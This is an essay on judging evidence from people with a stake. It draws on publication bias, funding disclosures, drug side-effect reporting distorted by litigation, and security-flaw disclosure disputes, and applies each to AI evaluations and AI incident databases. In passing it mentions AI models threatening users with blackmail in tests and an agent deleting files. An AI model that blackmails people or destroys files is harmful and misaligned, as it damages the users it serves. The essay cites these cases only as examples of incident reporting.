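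A company can also choose to publish only its successes. Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts. The bans came during a 2020 surge in hate speech that later subsided on every platform, so it might have fallen without them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or the first that seemed to work.

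Choices in a study's design and analysis can have the same effect. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. The p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect. In studies of possible harm to the 2020 election, Meta and its academic partners used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so they reported the effect as not significant.

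The stricter method is good practice in a study with many outcomes, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the standard was looser for effects the company would welcome. Readers can make the same comparison when an AI company sets different thresholds for announcing that a model is capable and announcing that it is dangerous.

Funding can bias a field even if every scientist in it is honest. Suppose six university laboratories test the same AI model by different methods and find that it misbehaves in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% of runs. If each publishes one paper, the average is 7%. A company then funds the two laboratories with the lowest figures, so each can publish five papers. The average across all 14 papers falls to 4.7%, although nobody has changed a result. If a foundation that worries about AI funds the two laboratories with the highest figures instead, the average rises to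 9.3%.

Companies can influence a field by choosing which laboratories to fund, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial selection. They can also fund sound research on other causes of a harm linked to their products. Coca-Cola paid for studies linking obesity to lack of exercise, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. A declaration of interests would name the funder in such cases, but not the laboratories the funder passed over.

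### Whether readers use declarations well

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment on how doctors respond to declared funding. They showed 269 specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three fictional drugs, and randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary said about funding (*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, NEJM, 2012).

The doctors had more confidence in rigorous trials and less in trials funded by drug companies. NEJM Clinician reports that they most trusted trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that company funding lowered the doctors' confidence about as much in high-quality studies as in low-quality ones. This worried his team, who argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, "not its funding disclosure" (quoted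 by the Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

Lundh's review gives the doctors some support, because sponsored studies favoured their sponsors even when they passed the usual quality checks. Rigour also does little to protect readers from selective reporting. Suppose a rigorous trial gives a favourable result for 90% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 18. A company that runs five such trials has a 23% chance of at least one favourable result if the drug is useless, and is almost certain to get one if the drug works. If it publishes one favourable trial and hides the rest, the ratio falls from 18 to about 4.4.

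A weaker trial that wrongly favours 20% of useless drugs starts with a ratio of 4.5, and the same trick reduces it to 1.5. The trick therefore divides the rigorous trial's ratio by about four and the weaker trial's by three, so doctors who suspect hidden trials are right to discount both. One purpose of registering trials publicly before they start is to show how many the company has run, which gives doctors less reason to discount the results. An AI company could similarly publish its planned evaluations before running them.

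The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the experiment was about funding, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes a trial in which readers of the medical journal *BMJ* found an article less believable when its authors declared that they worked for a fictional drug company. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, declarations made no significant difference to general practitioners, though the results were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

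In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) report an experiment conducted during normal peer review at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 2014 and 2018, the journal sent 1,480 manuscripts to reviewers, who did not know the authors' names. The researchers arranged for about half of the reviewers to receive the authors' declarations of interest. Each manuscript in the main analysis had at least one reviewer who received the declaration and one who did not.

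Reviewers scored each manuscript from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.74 from reviewers who received the declaration of interests and 2.70 from those who did not. For manuscripts whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet 78% of the reviewers who received declarations remembered seeing them, and reviewers strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it.

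Scores did not fall even for the manuscripts that reported commercial funding, which were 115 of the 525 with a declared conflict. This weakens one possible explanation for the overall result, that many of the declared interests were fairly harmless, such as grants from governments or universities. The sample of 115 was small, so a slight fall is possible, but the confidence interval excludes a drop of 0.4 points, the smallest that the journal's editors had thought would change a decision.

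John and colleagues suspect that reviewers did nothing because nobody had told them what to do. There is no agreed rule on whether a reviewer who learns of a conflict should recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or consult another expert. In an earlier survey at the same journal, reported by Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011) in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, most reviewers said they would not change their recommendation because of a conflict if they found no flaws in the paper. John and colleagues suggest that editors could assign an extra reviewer, or an expert in methods, to papers with serious conflicts. This would do more than a warning because it adds a check that doesn't require readers to guess the size of the bias.

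Declaring an interest can also affect the person who declares it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins they saw briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had a better view. Advisers whose pay depended on accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more if the volunteer guessed high suggested about $20 when the volunteers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did.

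The volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little, and they guessed higher than those who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, or may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect.

The same three researchers found the effect again in studies published in 2011. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. The effect may be weaker for an AI company, which has more to lose than an anonymous adviser in a laboratory because journalists and rivals may check its claims. Even so, a frank opening paragraph about commercial interests is no reason to discount the company's claims any less. Reading its report beside an independent test is a better precaution.

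Declarations may still do some good before anyone reads them. John and colleagues suggest that researchers who know they must declare a tie may avoid it or tone down their recommendations. Declarations also let others study how interests relate to results, as Lundh and colleagues did.

### Whether authors comply

Most of these experiments assume the declaration is accurate. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for funding, employment and joint research that linked the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period each journal asks about (three to five years).

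They found ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned one anywhere. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the authors should have declared. Such a declaration should therefore have lowered a reader's estimate of the chance of a tie only from 49% to 42%.

The definition of a tie was broad. A Microsoft grant counted even if the paper was about Twitter, and so did a joint paper with a company's employee. Some authors probably did not declare ties they thought irrelevant. But the count also missed some ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those editors.

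Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not release their data, because it would identify individual scientists, so readers have to trust their count. Their own declaration of interests is unusually detailed. It mentions conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for, and a Meta grant from which the researcher involved received no money.

The people who check papers also have interests. Editors with industry ties handled 35% of the papers that had academic editors, and none of those papers declared the ties. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process*, a survey of published reviews, found no declarations from the 31 editors it could identify. Excluding everyone with industry ties would be difficult, because almost all scientists with six or more papers in these journals had them.

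Authors who break the rules are seldom punished. ICMJE treats deliberately failing to declare an interest as misconduct, but it has no power to monitor journals or enforce its recommendations. Bočina, Mijatović and Marušić (2026), in *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*, searched a database of retractions and other editorial notices up to April 2026. They found 886 notices that cited conflicts of interest, including 748 retractions. A conflict was the only reason given for 32 of those retractions. The database includes corrections only when its staff or readers notice them, so journals may have corrected more declarations than it shows.

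Similar omissions occur in writing about AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. The article did not mention that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that such rules might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but the note did not name the companies.

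Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden". That is hard to prove, since a web search would reveal who founded a well-known company, but their complaint is fair because a lawmaker shouldn't have to search for seventeen names. They also favour rules that would make companies reveal more about AI risks, so the omission helps their side of the argument. Neither the omission nor their policy preference shows how much evidence a government should wait for.

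### AI conferences, preprints and company websites

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where the rules on declaring interests vary. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology from conferences, workshops and journals linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It counted a conflict of interest if at least one author listed a company affiliation. By that measure, 28% of all the papers had a conflict, as did more than a third of those from 2024.

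These conflicts were visible on the first page, so the figure does not measure concealment. It also leaves out academics who own shares or receive consulting fees. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the ACL's code of ethics does not require authors to declare their interests, although the same people have to do so when they write for journals. They recommend adding a statement or checkbox to paper submissions. By contrast, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, told authors in its 2025 paper template to declare both the funding for their work and related financial interests outside it.

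Many AI papers first appear as preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) advises authors to choose preprint archives that require declarations of interests and funding. That advice is for people who may later submit to a medical journal, and it does not bind AI researchers or the archives.

Journal rules do not cover blog posts and system cards unless the company also submits the work to a journal. An editor can refuse a paper that lacks a declaration, but a company that publishes on its own website has no outside editor, and the same is largely true of testing firms' announcements and safety organisations' reports. Some organisations declare their interests voluntarily, though not always promptly. The research group Epoch AI, for example, was late to declare OpenAI's funding of a mathematics test.

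A missing declaration in a blog post is therefore very weak evidence that the reporter has nothing to declare. The largest conflict in a system card is obvious because the company's name is on the cover. A reader learns more by checking what ICMJE asks of sponsors: who designed the tests, who outside the company saw the data, and whether those people could publish without its permission.

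## How drug-safety systems handle reports from interested parties

Drug regulators are much less selective than journal editors. They accept reports of side effects from patients, doctors, manufacturers and even lawyers who are suing those manufacturers. They record what kind of source each report came from and decide later how much weight to give it.

### From the patient to the regulator

A spontaneous report describes a medical problem in somebody who took a medicine. A health professional or a member of the public sends it on their own initiative, not as part of a study. The definition comes from ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The process has four steps:

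1. Somebody tells the manufacturer or a regulator about the problem. It can be a doctor, a patient, a relative or the patient's lawyer.
2. The recipient checks that the report includes at least one medical problem, one suspected medicine, one identifiable patient and one identifiable reporter. "Identifiable" only means that there is evidence the person exists, so the reporter can stay anonymous. A claim that twenty patients fell ill doesn't qualify until somebody supplies details of individual patients.
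3. If the problem is serious and the medicine's label does not mention it, the manufacturer has to send the report to the regulator within 15 calendar days. Serious problems include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects.
4. The regulator adds the report to a database, where its staff and outside researchers look for patterns.

The US rules, in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, set the same 15-day deadline. Manufacturers must send their other reports every quarter for three years after the drug's approval, then every year.

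A manufacturer that reports harm from its own drug is making a statement against its interest, but US rules reduce what it loses by letting it deny that the report is an admission that the drug caused the problem. Hiding reports is riskier, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may withdraw its approval of the drug. Kartik and colleagues' theory suggests that concealment should be penalised more than disclosure, as it is here. But the law requires these reports, so sending one is not a sign of unusual candour.

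ICH also tells manufacturers to keep the reporter's own description of the problem and to label the company's evaluation as coming from the company. Regulators can then distinguish what the patient or doctor observed from what the company concluded.

### Why regulators accept reports without proof

The FDA does not require proof that a drug caused the reported problem. It warns in its slides that the information in a report "reflects only the reporter's observations and opinions" and that nobody has verified it.

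Regulators tolerate such weak evidence because trials miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 users, and the manufacturer tests it on 3,000 people before approval. The trials have only a 26% chance of including even one case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure. If doctors report one case in twenty, the regulator will receive about five reports. A rule against reports that lack proof, or that come from people with a stake, could easily exclude most of the five. Keeping a mistaken report does little harm as long as nobody treats it as proof.

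### What the format records about the reporter

Manufacturers and regulators exchange these reports in an international electronic format, ICH E2B. One field records whether the reporter is a physician, a pharmacist, another health professional, a lawyer, or a consumer or anyone else. Other fields identify the organisation that sent the report, often the manufacturer, so a regulator can distinguish the person who supplied the information from the company that passed it on.

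The reporter code is much cruder than a declaration of interests. It doesn't distinguish a doctor who owns shares in a rival manufacturer from other doctors, or a patient who is suing from other patients. But it is quick to fill in, and researchers can use it to recalculate a result without a whole class of reporters.

### The reporting odds ratio

Researchers cannot calculate from the reports alone how common a side effect is, because they don't know how many people took the drug without trouble or how many cases went unreported. Instead, they compare the mix of problems reported for one drug with the mix reported for all the others.

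The acne drug isotretinoin, which the FDA approved in 1982, shows how this works and how it can mislead. Some early studies linked it to inflammatory bowel disease, long-term gut inflammation whose main forms are Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, analysed the FDA's reports from 2004 to September 2024. The lower row of the table is calculated from their totals and published ratio.

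| Problems in reports about | Inflammatory bowel disease | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin | a = 5,278 | b = 136,882 |
| All other drugs | c = about 3,600 | d = about 54.2 million |

The reporting odds ratio, (a/b) ÷ (c/d), is 579 here. A ratio of 1 would mean that bowel disease made up the same share of problems for isotretinoin as for other drugs. Researchers usually call a pattern a signal, meaning it is worth investigating, if there are at least three reports and the whole 95% confidence interval is above 1.

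The ratio would be high if isotretinoin caused a lot of bowel disease, or if people who had taken isotretinoin and had bowel disease were much more likely than others to send a report. Chen and colleagues also used three other formulas, and all of them gave a strong signal. But every formula used the same four numbers, so their agreement could not show which explanation was right.

### The lawyers' reports

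*Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (Stobaugh and colleagues, 2013) found 2,214 reports in the FDA's database for 2003 to 2011 that linked the acne drug isotretinoin to inflammatory bowel disease. Lawyers had sent 1,944 of them (87.8%), physicians 132 and consumers 112. Across all drugs, lawyers sent only 3.6% of reports. The paper calculated a "signal inflation factor" of 5.82 for the lawyers' effect, which it described as a clear distortion.

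The later analysis found a similar pattern. Legal professionals sent 4,483 of the 5,278 reports, or 85%. About 86% of the reports dated from 2009 to 2014, when patients were suing isotretinoin's manufacturers in the United States, and since 2018 there have been fewer than ten a year. Any effect of the drug on the gut would have continued after the lawsuits ended, so the drop suggests that litigation drove most of the reporting.

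None of this shows that the lawyers invented anything. Stobaugh and colleagues did not check whether the reports were accurate, and a lawyer's client may well have taken isotretinoin and developed bowel disease. Some people who take the drug would develop the disease by coincidence. Law firms had a reason to find and report those people, but nobody had a similar reason to find people who developed bowel disease after taking other drugs, such as antihistamines.

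If the lawyers' reports are removed and everything else in the table stays the same, *a* falls from 5,278 to 795 and the ratio falls from 579 to about 87, which is still a very strong signal. This estimate is rough, because a full recalculation would also remove lawyers' reports about other problems and other drugs. Even so, excluding the openly interested reporters did not settle whether isotretinoin causes bowel disease.

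A ratio of 87 can have an innocent explanation. In the same database, the acne drug isotretinoin has a ratio of 91 for unintended pregnancy, although it does not cause pregnancy. Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so doctors and manufacturers presumably report pregnancies among its users that they would not report with another drug.

### Why the lawyer code misses some interested reports

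The lawyer code also identifies only some of the reports that lawsuits produce. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, point out that law firms' campaigns lead to some reports that are labelled as consumer reports or leave the occupation blank. They studied osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, in people who took tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the subject of US lawsuits.

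Lawyers had sent 84.5% of the 7,027 reports, and the ratio was 157.9. Removing their reports only from the count of cases, as in the isotretinoin calculation, would lower the ratio to about 24. When Qi and colleagues used only reports from health professionals, the ratio was 6.33. The ratio of 87 for isotretinoin came from the same kind of subtraction, so it may also be too high.

In countries where lawyers had sent few or no such reports, the ratio was 6.24 (Canada, based on just three cases) and 10.5 (Japan, based on 18). HIV itself is associated with bone death, and the ratio fell to 2.75 when the comparison included only Japanese patients with HIV. Most of the original figure therefore reflected who was reporting, and some of the rest reflected the illness the drug was treating.

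The Canadian and Japanese figures are useful corroboration because they depend much less on American lawsuits. A European check on isotretinoin is less convincing. Chen and colleagues treated the European Union's database as independent validation and found an even higher ratio for bowel disease there, 831. But 63% of the isotretinoin cases in that database came from outside the European Economic Area, and manufacturers often have to send the same case to several regulators. Many of the American lawyers' reports are probably in both the American and European databases, so the European ratio adds little evidence.

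### Studies with a comparison group

Better evidence came from studies that counted how many people developed bowel disease with and without the drug. Gupta, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, used health records to match 61,894 acne patients who had taken isotretinoin with the same number who hadn't. The matching accounted for earlier antibiotic treatment, which could otherwise have distorted the comparison.

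The hazard ratio compares how quickly new cases appear in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. It was 0.88 for inflammatory bowel disease (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.57), 1.05 for ulcerative colitis and 0.69 for Crohn's disease. The interval for inflammatory bowel disease excludes anything like the increase that the spontaneous reports seemed to imply. It does include a risk up to 57% higher, so the paper's title is slightly overstated.

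Half of the team works in dermatology, a field that relies on isotretinoin, so these researchers have an interest too. But other research supports the team's conclusion. *Acne therapy with isotretinoin is well tolerated* (Cutrona, Cices and colleagues, 2026) reports that large cohort studies, case-control analyses and meta-analyses have found no meaningful link.

The suspicion has still affected treatment. Cutrona and colleagues write that doctors remain reluctant to prescribe isotretinoin to people who already have bowel disease, and that undertreated acne can leave permanent scars. They followed 37 such patients who took the drug, most of whom had their disease under control. Four had a flare-up or stopped treatment because of bowel symptoms, and the researchers attributed these events largely to other causes. With so few patients and no comparison group, the study offers only modest reassurance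 for people with bowel disease, and little evidence about whether the drug causes the disease in others.

### Publicity that produces reports

A lawsuit, an official warning or a news story can prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves. ICH calls this stimulated reporting and tells manufacturers to treat these reports, and any they receive through litigation, as ordinary spontaneous reports.

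Suppose 1,000 people a year develop an illness while taking a certain drug, but the drug causes none of the cases. If doctors report 1% of them, the regulator receives 10 reports a year. If a law firm's television campaign then raises the reporting rate to 30%, the regulator receives 300, although no more people are ill than before.

A large number of reports about one drug can also hide a problem with another, because they raise the background rate to which researchers compare every other drug. When Qi and colleagues removed the drugs that dominated the reports of bone death, including the HIV drugs in the lawsuits, the ratios for other drugs rose about 2.35-fold.

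### Reports that manufacturers did not send

Manufacturers have the opposite interest to the lawyers. In June 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that Roche had collected about 80,000 reports through a support programme for patients in the United States without checking whether they described side effects it should have reported. The reports included 15,161 deaths. Nobody knew how many of those patients had died of the illnesses Roche's medicines were treating. The agency later concluded that the unreported cases did not change the medicines' balance of benefits and risks.

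British inspectors uncovered the backlog by visiting the company. They couldn't have found it by analysing the regulators' databases, since the reports weren't in them. The lawyers' reports about isotretinoin were easy to notice because the database held thousands of them, coded as coming from lawyers. If a regulator watches only for exaggeration, it will catch interested critics more often than interested manufacturers.

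### Grading a single case

Regulators and researchers also assess whether a drug caused the problem in a particular patient. In the system developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an assessor uses judgement to place the case in one of six categories, such as "certain", "possible" or "unlikely". The Naranjo scale, from 1981, uses ten questions with points for each answer. A total of 9 or more means the drug was a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful one. The table shows six of the questions, in simplified wording, each with a possible version for an AI incident.

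| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Possible question about an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the problem begin after the patient took it? | +2 | −1 | Did the damage follow the model's actions? |
| Did the problem improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | Did the damage stop when somebody switched the model off? |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Does it happen again in a rerun under the same conditions? |
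| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Could a person or another program have caused it? |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Does it happen in a control run without the suspected cause? |
| Does objective evidence confirm the problem? | +1 | 0 | Do the affected organisation's own records confirm it? |

A rash scores 7 if it appears after a dose, fades when the patient stops taking the drug, returns with the next dose and has no other likely cause. That score means the drug probably caused the rash. Bowel disease that a hospital confirms after a course of isotretinoin scores 2 for timing and 1 for objective evidence, but loses 1 because it has other possible causes. If the disease persists after treatment ends, the total is 2, which makes the drug only a "possible" cause. Thousands of such cases would not show whether the disease was more common among people who took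 the drug than among people who did not.

None of the ten questions is about who sent the report, so a lawyer's report and a doctor's get the same score if the facts are the same. The reporter's interest still matters, because the reporter supplies many of the answers. By 2008, researchers had devised at least 34 grading methods but had not agreed on which was best.

### What carries over to AI incident databases

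Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, takes submissions from anyone, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development monitors incidents through news coverage. Both depend heavily on what journalists choose to write about, so stimulated reporting is likely to be a bigger problem for them than for drug regulators. After the 2025 headlines about blackmail, users had more reason to report threatening replies from chatbots, and journalists to write about them.

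AI incident databases could easily adopt reporter codes. They could record whether each report came from the company that made the model, a rival, a testing firm, a safety organisation, an employee, a customer or a lawyer, and separately record who witnessed the event. Researchers could then check whether a pattern remained after excluding reports from, say, firms that sell protection against the behaviour. The isotretinoin case suggests that this check should be a first step. Editors would also need to merge duplicates, since a single incident can generate hundreds of news stories.

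A reporting odds ratio would be easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose 40 of 200 reports about one company's agent involve deleted files, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about other AI systems. The ratio is (40/160) ÷ (50/950), or 4.75. The agent might be more prone to deleting files, or programmers might give it access to their files while people use the other systems mainly for conversation. The second explanation resembles the case of the HIV drug, where the illness accounted for part of the drug's apparent effect.

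Drug researchers can follow up reports with health records, which also show who took a drug and stayed well. Outsiders rarely have comparable usage records for AI models, so they can't calculate an incident rate, even where laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents.

AI models also change far faster than drugs. Isotretinoin is the same molecule it was in 1982, so doctors can still learn from patients who took it decades ago. A company may replace an AI model within months, or keep the name but change the model's instructions, tools and safeguards. Some later Claude models behaved very differently from Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail tests. An incident report that omits the exact version and settings may therefore describe a system that nobody uses any more.

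AI incidents are easier to investigate than drug reactions in one respect. Engineers can run the same model hundreds of times in an isolated copy of the original setting and compare the results with control runs, whereas doctors can seldom give a patient a suspect drug again just to see whether the harm returns. The control runs would supply the comparison group that spontaneous reports lack, if the company keeps the old version of the model and the logs and lets outsiders use them.

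## How security research handles flaw reports from people with a stake

Security researchers look for flaws in software and hardware that an attacker could exploit. Many of them earn money or a reputation from what they find, and some work for competitors of the company that made the product. People in the field mostly ignore these motives and ask for a demonstration that others can repeat.

### Private notice and a deadline

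Coordinated disclosure is the usual procedure for making a flaw known. The finder tells the maker privately, allows a set time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Private notice lets the maker protect users before attackers learn about the flaw, and the deadline stops the maker from keeping it secret.

Google Project Zero, a team at Google that searches for flaws in widely used products, follows a well-known version of this procedure. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the current rules:

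1. The team sends the maker a technical description of the flaw and starts a 90-day deadline.
2. If the maker gives users a fix within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people have time to install it. A fix on day 47 leads to publication on day 77.
3. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway. A maker that can finish within another 14 days may ask for a grace period, which moves publication to day 120.
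4. If attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the maker has 7 days instead of 90.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier publicity. About a week after reporting a flaw to the maker, it now announces the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explains that many flaws are in components such as chips and their drivers. A phone company has to build the chip maker's fix into its own update before its customers are safe, so it benefits from knowing a fix is coming.

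Google competes with many of the companies whose products its Project Zero team examines, so the team has a conflict of interest. By Thompson's measures, a fixed disclosure deadline makes the conflict less severe because it reduces the team's latitude. Project Zero cannot give a competitor one week and a partner one year without breaking its own published rule, and the announced dates help outsiders check whether it has followed that rule. The team still has latitude in choosing which products to examine.

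### What a demonstration can settle

Suppose a company would announce a flaw in a rival's product 90% of the time if the flaw were real and 50% of the time if it were not. Its announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises a 10% belief in the flaw to only 17%. Now suppose an independent engineer runs the company's test, which would succeed 90% of the time if the flaw were real and 1% of the time if it were not. If the test succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 90, which on its own raises a 10% belief to 91%, and the company's motive hardly affects that ratio.

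A successful test shows that a flaw exists but not how much it matters. Security specialists rate severity with a standard formula that turns their judgements into a score out of 10. In CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), US government specialists gave a flaw in a medical transmitter 8.9, just below the 9.0 that counts as critical. They judged that an attack would be difficult. If they had judged it easy and changed nothing else, the score would have been 10. The score also leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt the attack.

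Some flaws are too dangerous to demonstrate fully in public. Nobody can test an attack on a defibrillator inside a patient, and publishing working attack code may help criminals. Readers then depend on the few reviewers who have seen the details, as with the cryptography findings of December 2026, so the reviewers' interests matter.

### MedSec, Muddy Waters and St. Jude Medical

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters said that heart devices made by St. Jude Medical were dangerously insecure, and that it had bet that the company's share price would fall. To make such a bet, known as a short sale, an investor borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return them. Someone who sells 1,000 borrowed shares at $80 and buys them back at $75 makes $5,000 before costs.

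The research came from MedSec, a security firm. *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, published by Hedge Fund Alpha, reproduces Muddy Waters's report, which describes two attacks that MedSec had demonstrated, one that made a device malfunction and one that drained its battery. Muddy Waters wrote that low-level hackers could apparently exploit the main weaknesses from about 50 feet away, and that the attacks could in theory happen on a very large scale. It saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years while it recalled and repaired its devices. That estimate included one type of device that MedSec had not studied.

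Both firms' interests were clear from the start. Muddy Waters declared its short sale and wrote that MedSec's pay depended partly on the profits. Muddy Waters' founder, Carson Block, said that MedSec would receive a licensing fee and a percentage of any gain, according to *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*. Muddy Waters' report also quoted a cardiologist, Hemal Nayak, who was telling patients to unplug their home transmitters, and disclosed that he was MedSec's medical adviser and a board member.

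The firms did not notify St. Jude privately, saying they were not confident that the company would put patients before profits. Private notice would also have worked against their financial interest, because shareholders have little reason to sell if a company has fixed a flaw before they hear of it.

St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms for defamation. Some independent researchers also had doubts. *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (University of Michigan, 2016) describes how a team reproduced the error messages that Muddy Waters had presented as evidence of a successful "crash" attack. The same messages appeared when a working defibrillator's wires were not connected to anything. The team called the evidence inconclusive, not false. It declared no financial relationship with either side, though its leader, Kevin Fu, had co-founded a medical device security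 start-up.

Muddy Waters's lawyers then hired the security firm Bishop Fox, which brought in outside experts. One of them, the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes the work in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* and discloses that Bishop Fox paid him. The experts watched MedSec make a defibrillator deliver shocks and confirmed the shocks with an electrical meter. In less than three hours, they also modified a second home transmitter themselves and used it to send commands to a defibrillator from several feet away.

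Green's team was working for one side of a lawsuit, but government agencies and the manufacturer later confirmed much of what MedSec had found. In January 2017 the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security announced that the transmitter had security flaws, and St. Jude, which Abbott Laboratories had just bought, released a fix for the worst of them. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) confirmed flaws in the pacemakers that August, and CISA's *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator* (2018) confirmed similar ones in the defibrillators the following April.

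| What Muddy Waters claimed | What others found |
|---|---|
| Attackers could interfere with the devices by radio | The government advisories confirmed this for pacemakers and defibrillators |
| Attackers could drain the batteries | The advisories confirmed this too |
| Error messages showed a successful "crash" attack | A defibrillator with disconnected wires gave the same messages |
| Low-level hackers could exploit key weaknesses | The advisories said an attacker would need "high skill" |
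| An attack could happen on a very large scale | Green called an attack through the company's servers "strictly hypothetical" |
| A recall would probably halt sales for about two years | A recall a year later involved a software update, and Abbott installed it in new pacemakers from the same week |

The recall covered about 465,000 pacemakers, according to *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017). Each update took about three minutes at a doctor's office. Neither Abbott nor the FDA knew of any attacks on patients, and neither advised anyone to have a pacemaker removed.

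Some of the advice given with the warnings could have harmed patients. Muddy Waters had wanted St. Jude to switch off the implants' radio connection immediately, but the 2018 advisory advised against permanently disabling the radio for most patients because home monitoring improves survival. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the FDA told patients to keep using their transmitters so that they would receive the fixes. Patients who followed Nayak's advice to unplug their transmitters would not have received the fixes.

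St. Jude's own risk ratings were no more reliable. The FDA wrote in a 2017 warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686*, that the company had commissioned an outside security assessment in 2014 but failed to apply its findings accurately. The company rated its remaining risks as acceptable, although the assessors had found several that it did not adequately control. The assessors had also warned that a universal code could unlock the company's high-voltage devices, but St. Jude treated the code as an emergency safety feature and did not list it as a hazard.

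The same letter describes a separate problem, in which lithium deposits drained some batteries too early. When a supplier's analysis contained evidence of these deposits, St. Jude repeatedly concluded that the cause "could not be determined" and left those cases out of its risk estimate. In November 2014 it told its medical advisers that the deposits had caused no serious injuries or deaths. Less than three months earlier, it had finished examining a device linked to a death.

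The letter somewhat supports the two firms' distrust of St. Jude, but not their decision to skip private notice. They could have told the company privately, set a deadline and published when it expired, whether or not St. Jude had acted. Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* reports that the lawsuit was quietly settled in February 2018, so there was no verdict on who had misled the public.

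### CTS Labs and AMD

On 13 March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in processors and related chips made by AMD, less than 24 hours after telling AMD about them. CTS claimed that the flaws could put lives at risk (Axios, *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism*, 2018) and promoted them with a dedicated website and video interviews. Within about three hours Viceroy Research, a short seller, published a 25-page report that valued AMD at "$0.00" and predicted bankruptcy, but AMD's shares rose that day.

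CTS declared its interests much more vaguely than Muddy Waters did. It wrote that "we may have, directly or indirectly, an economic interest" in the share prices of companies it reported on. Readers couldn't tell from this whether CTS had bet heavily against AMD or had no bet at all.

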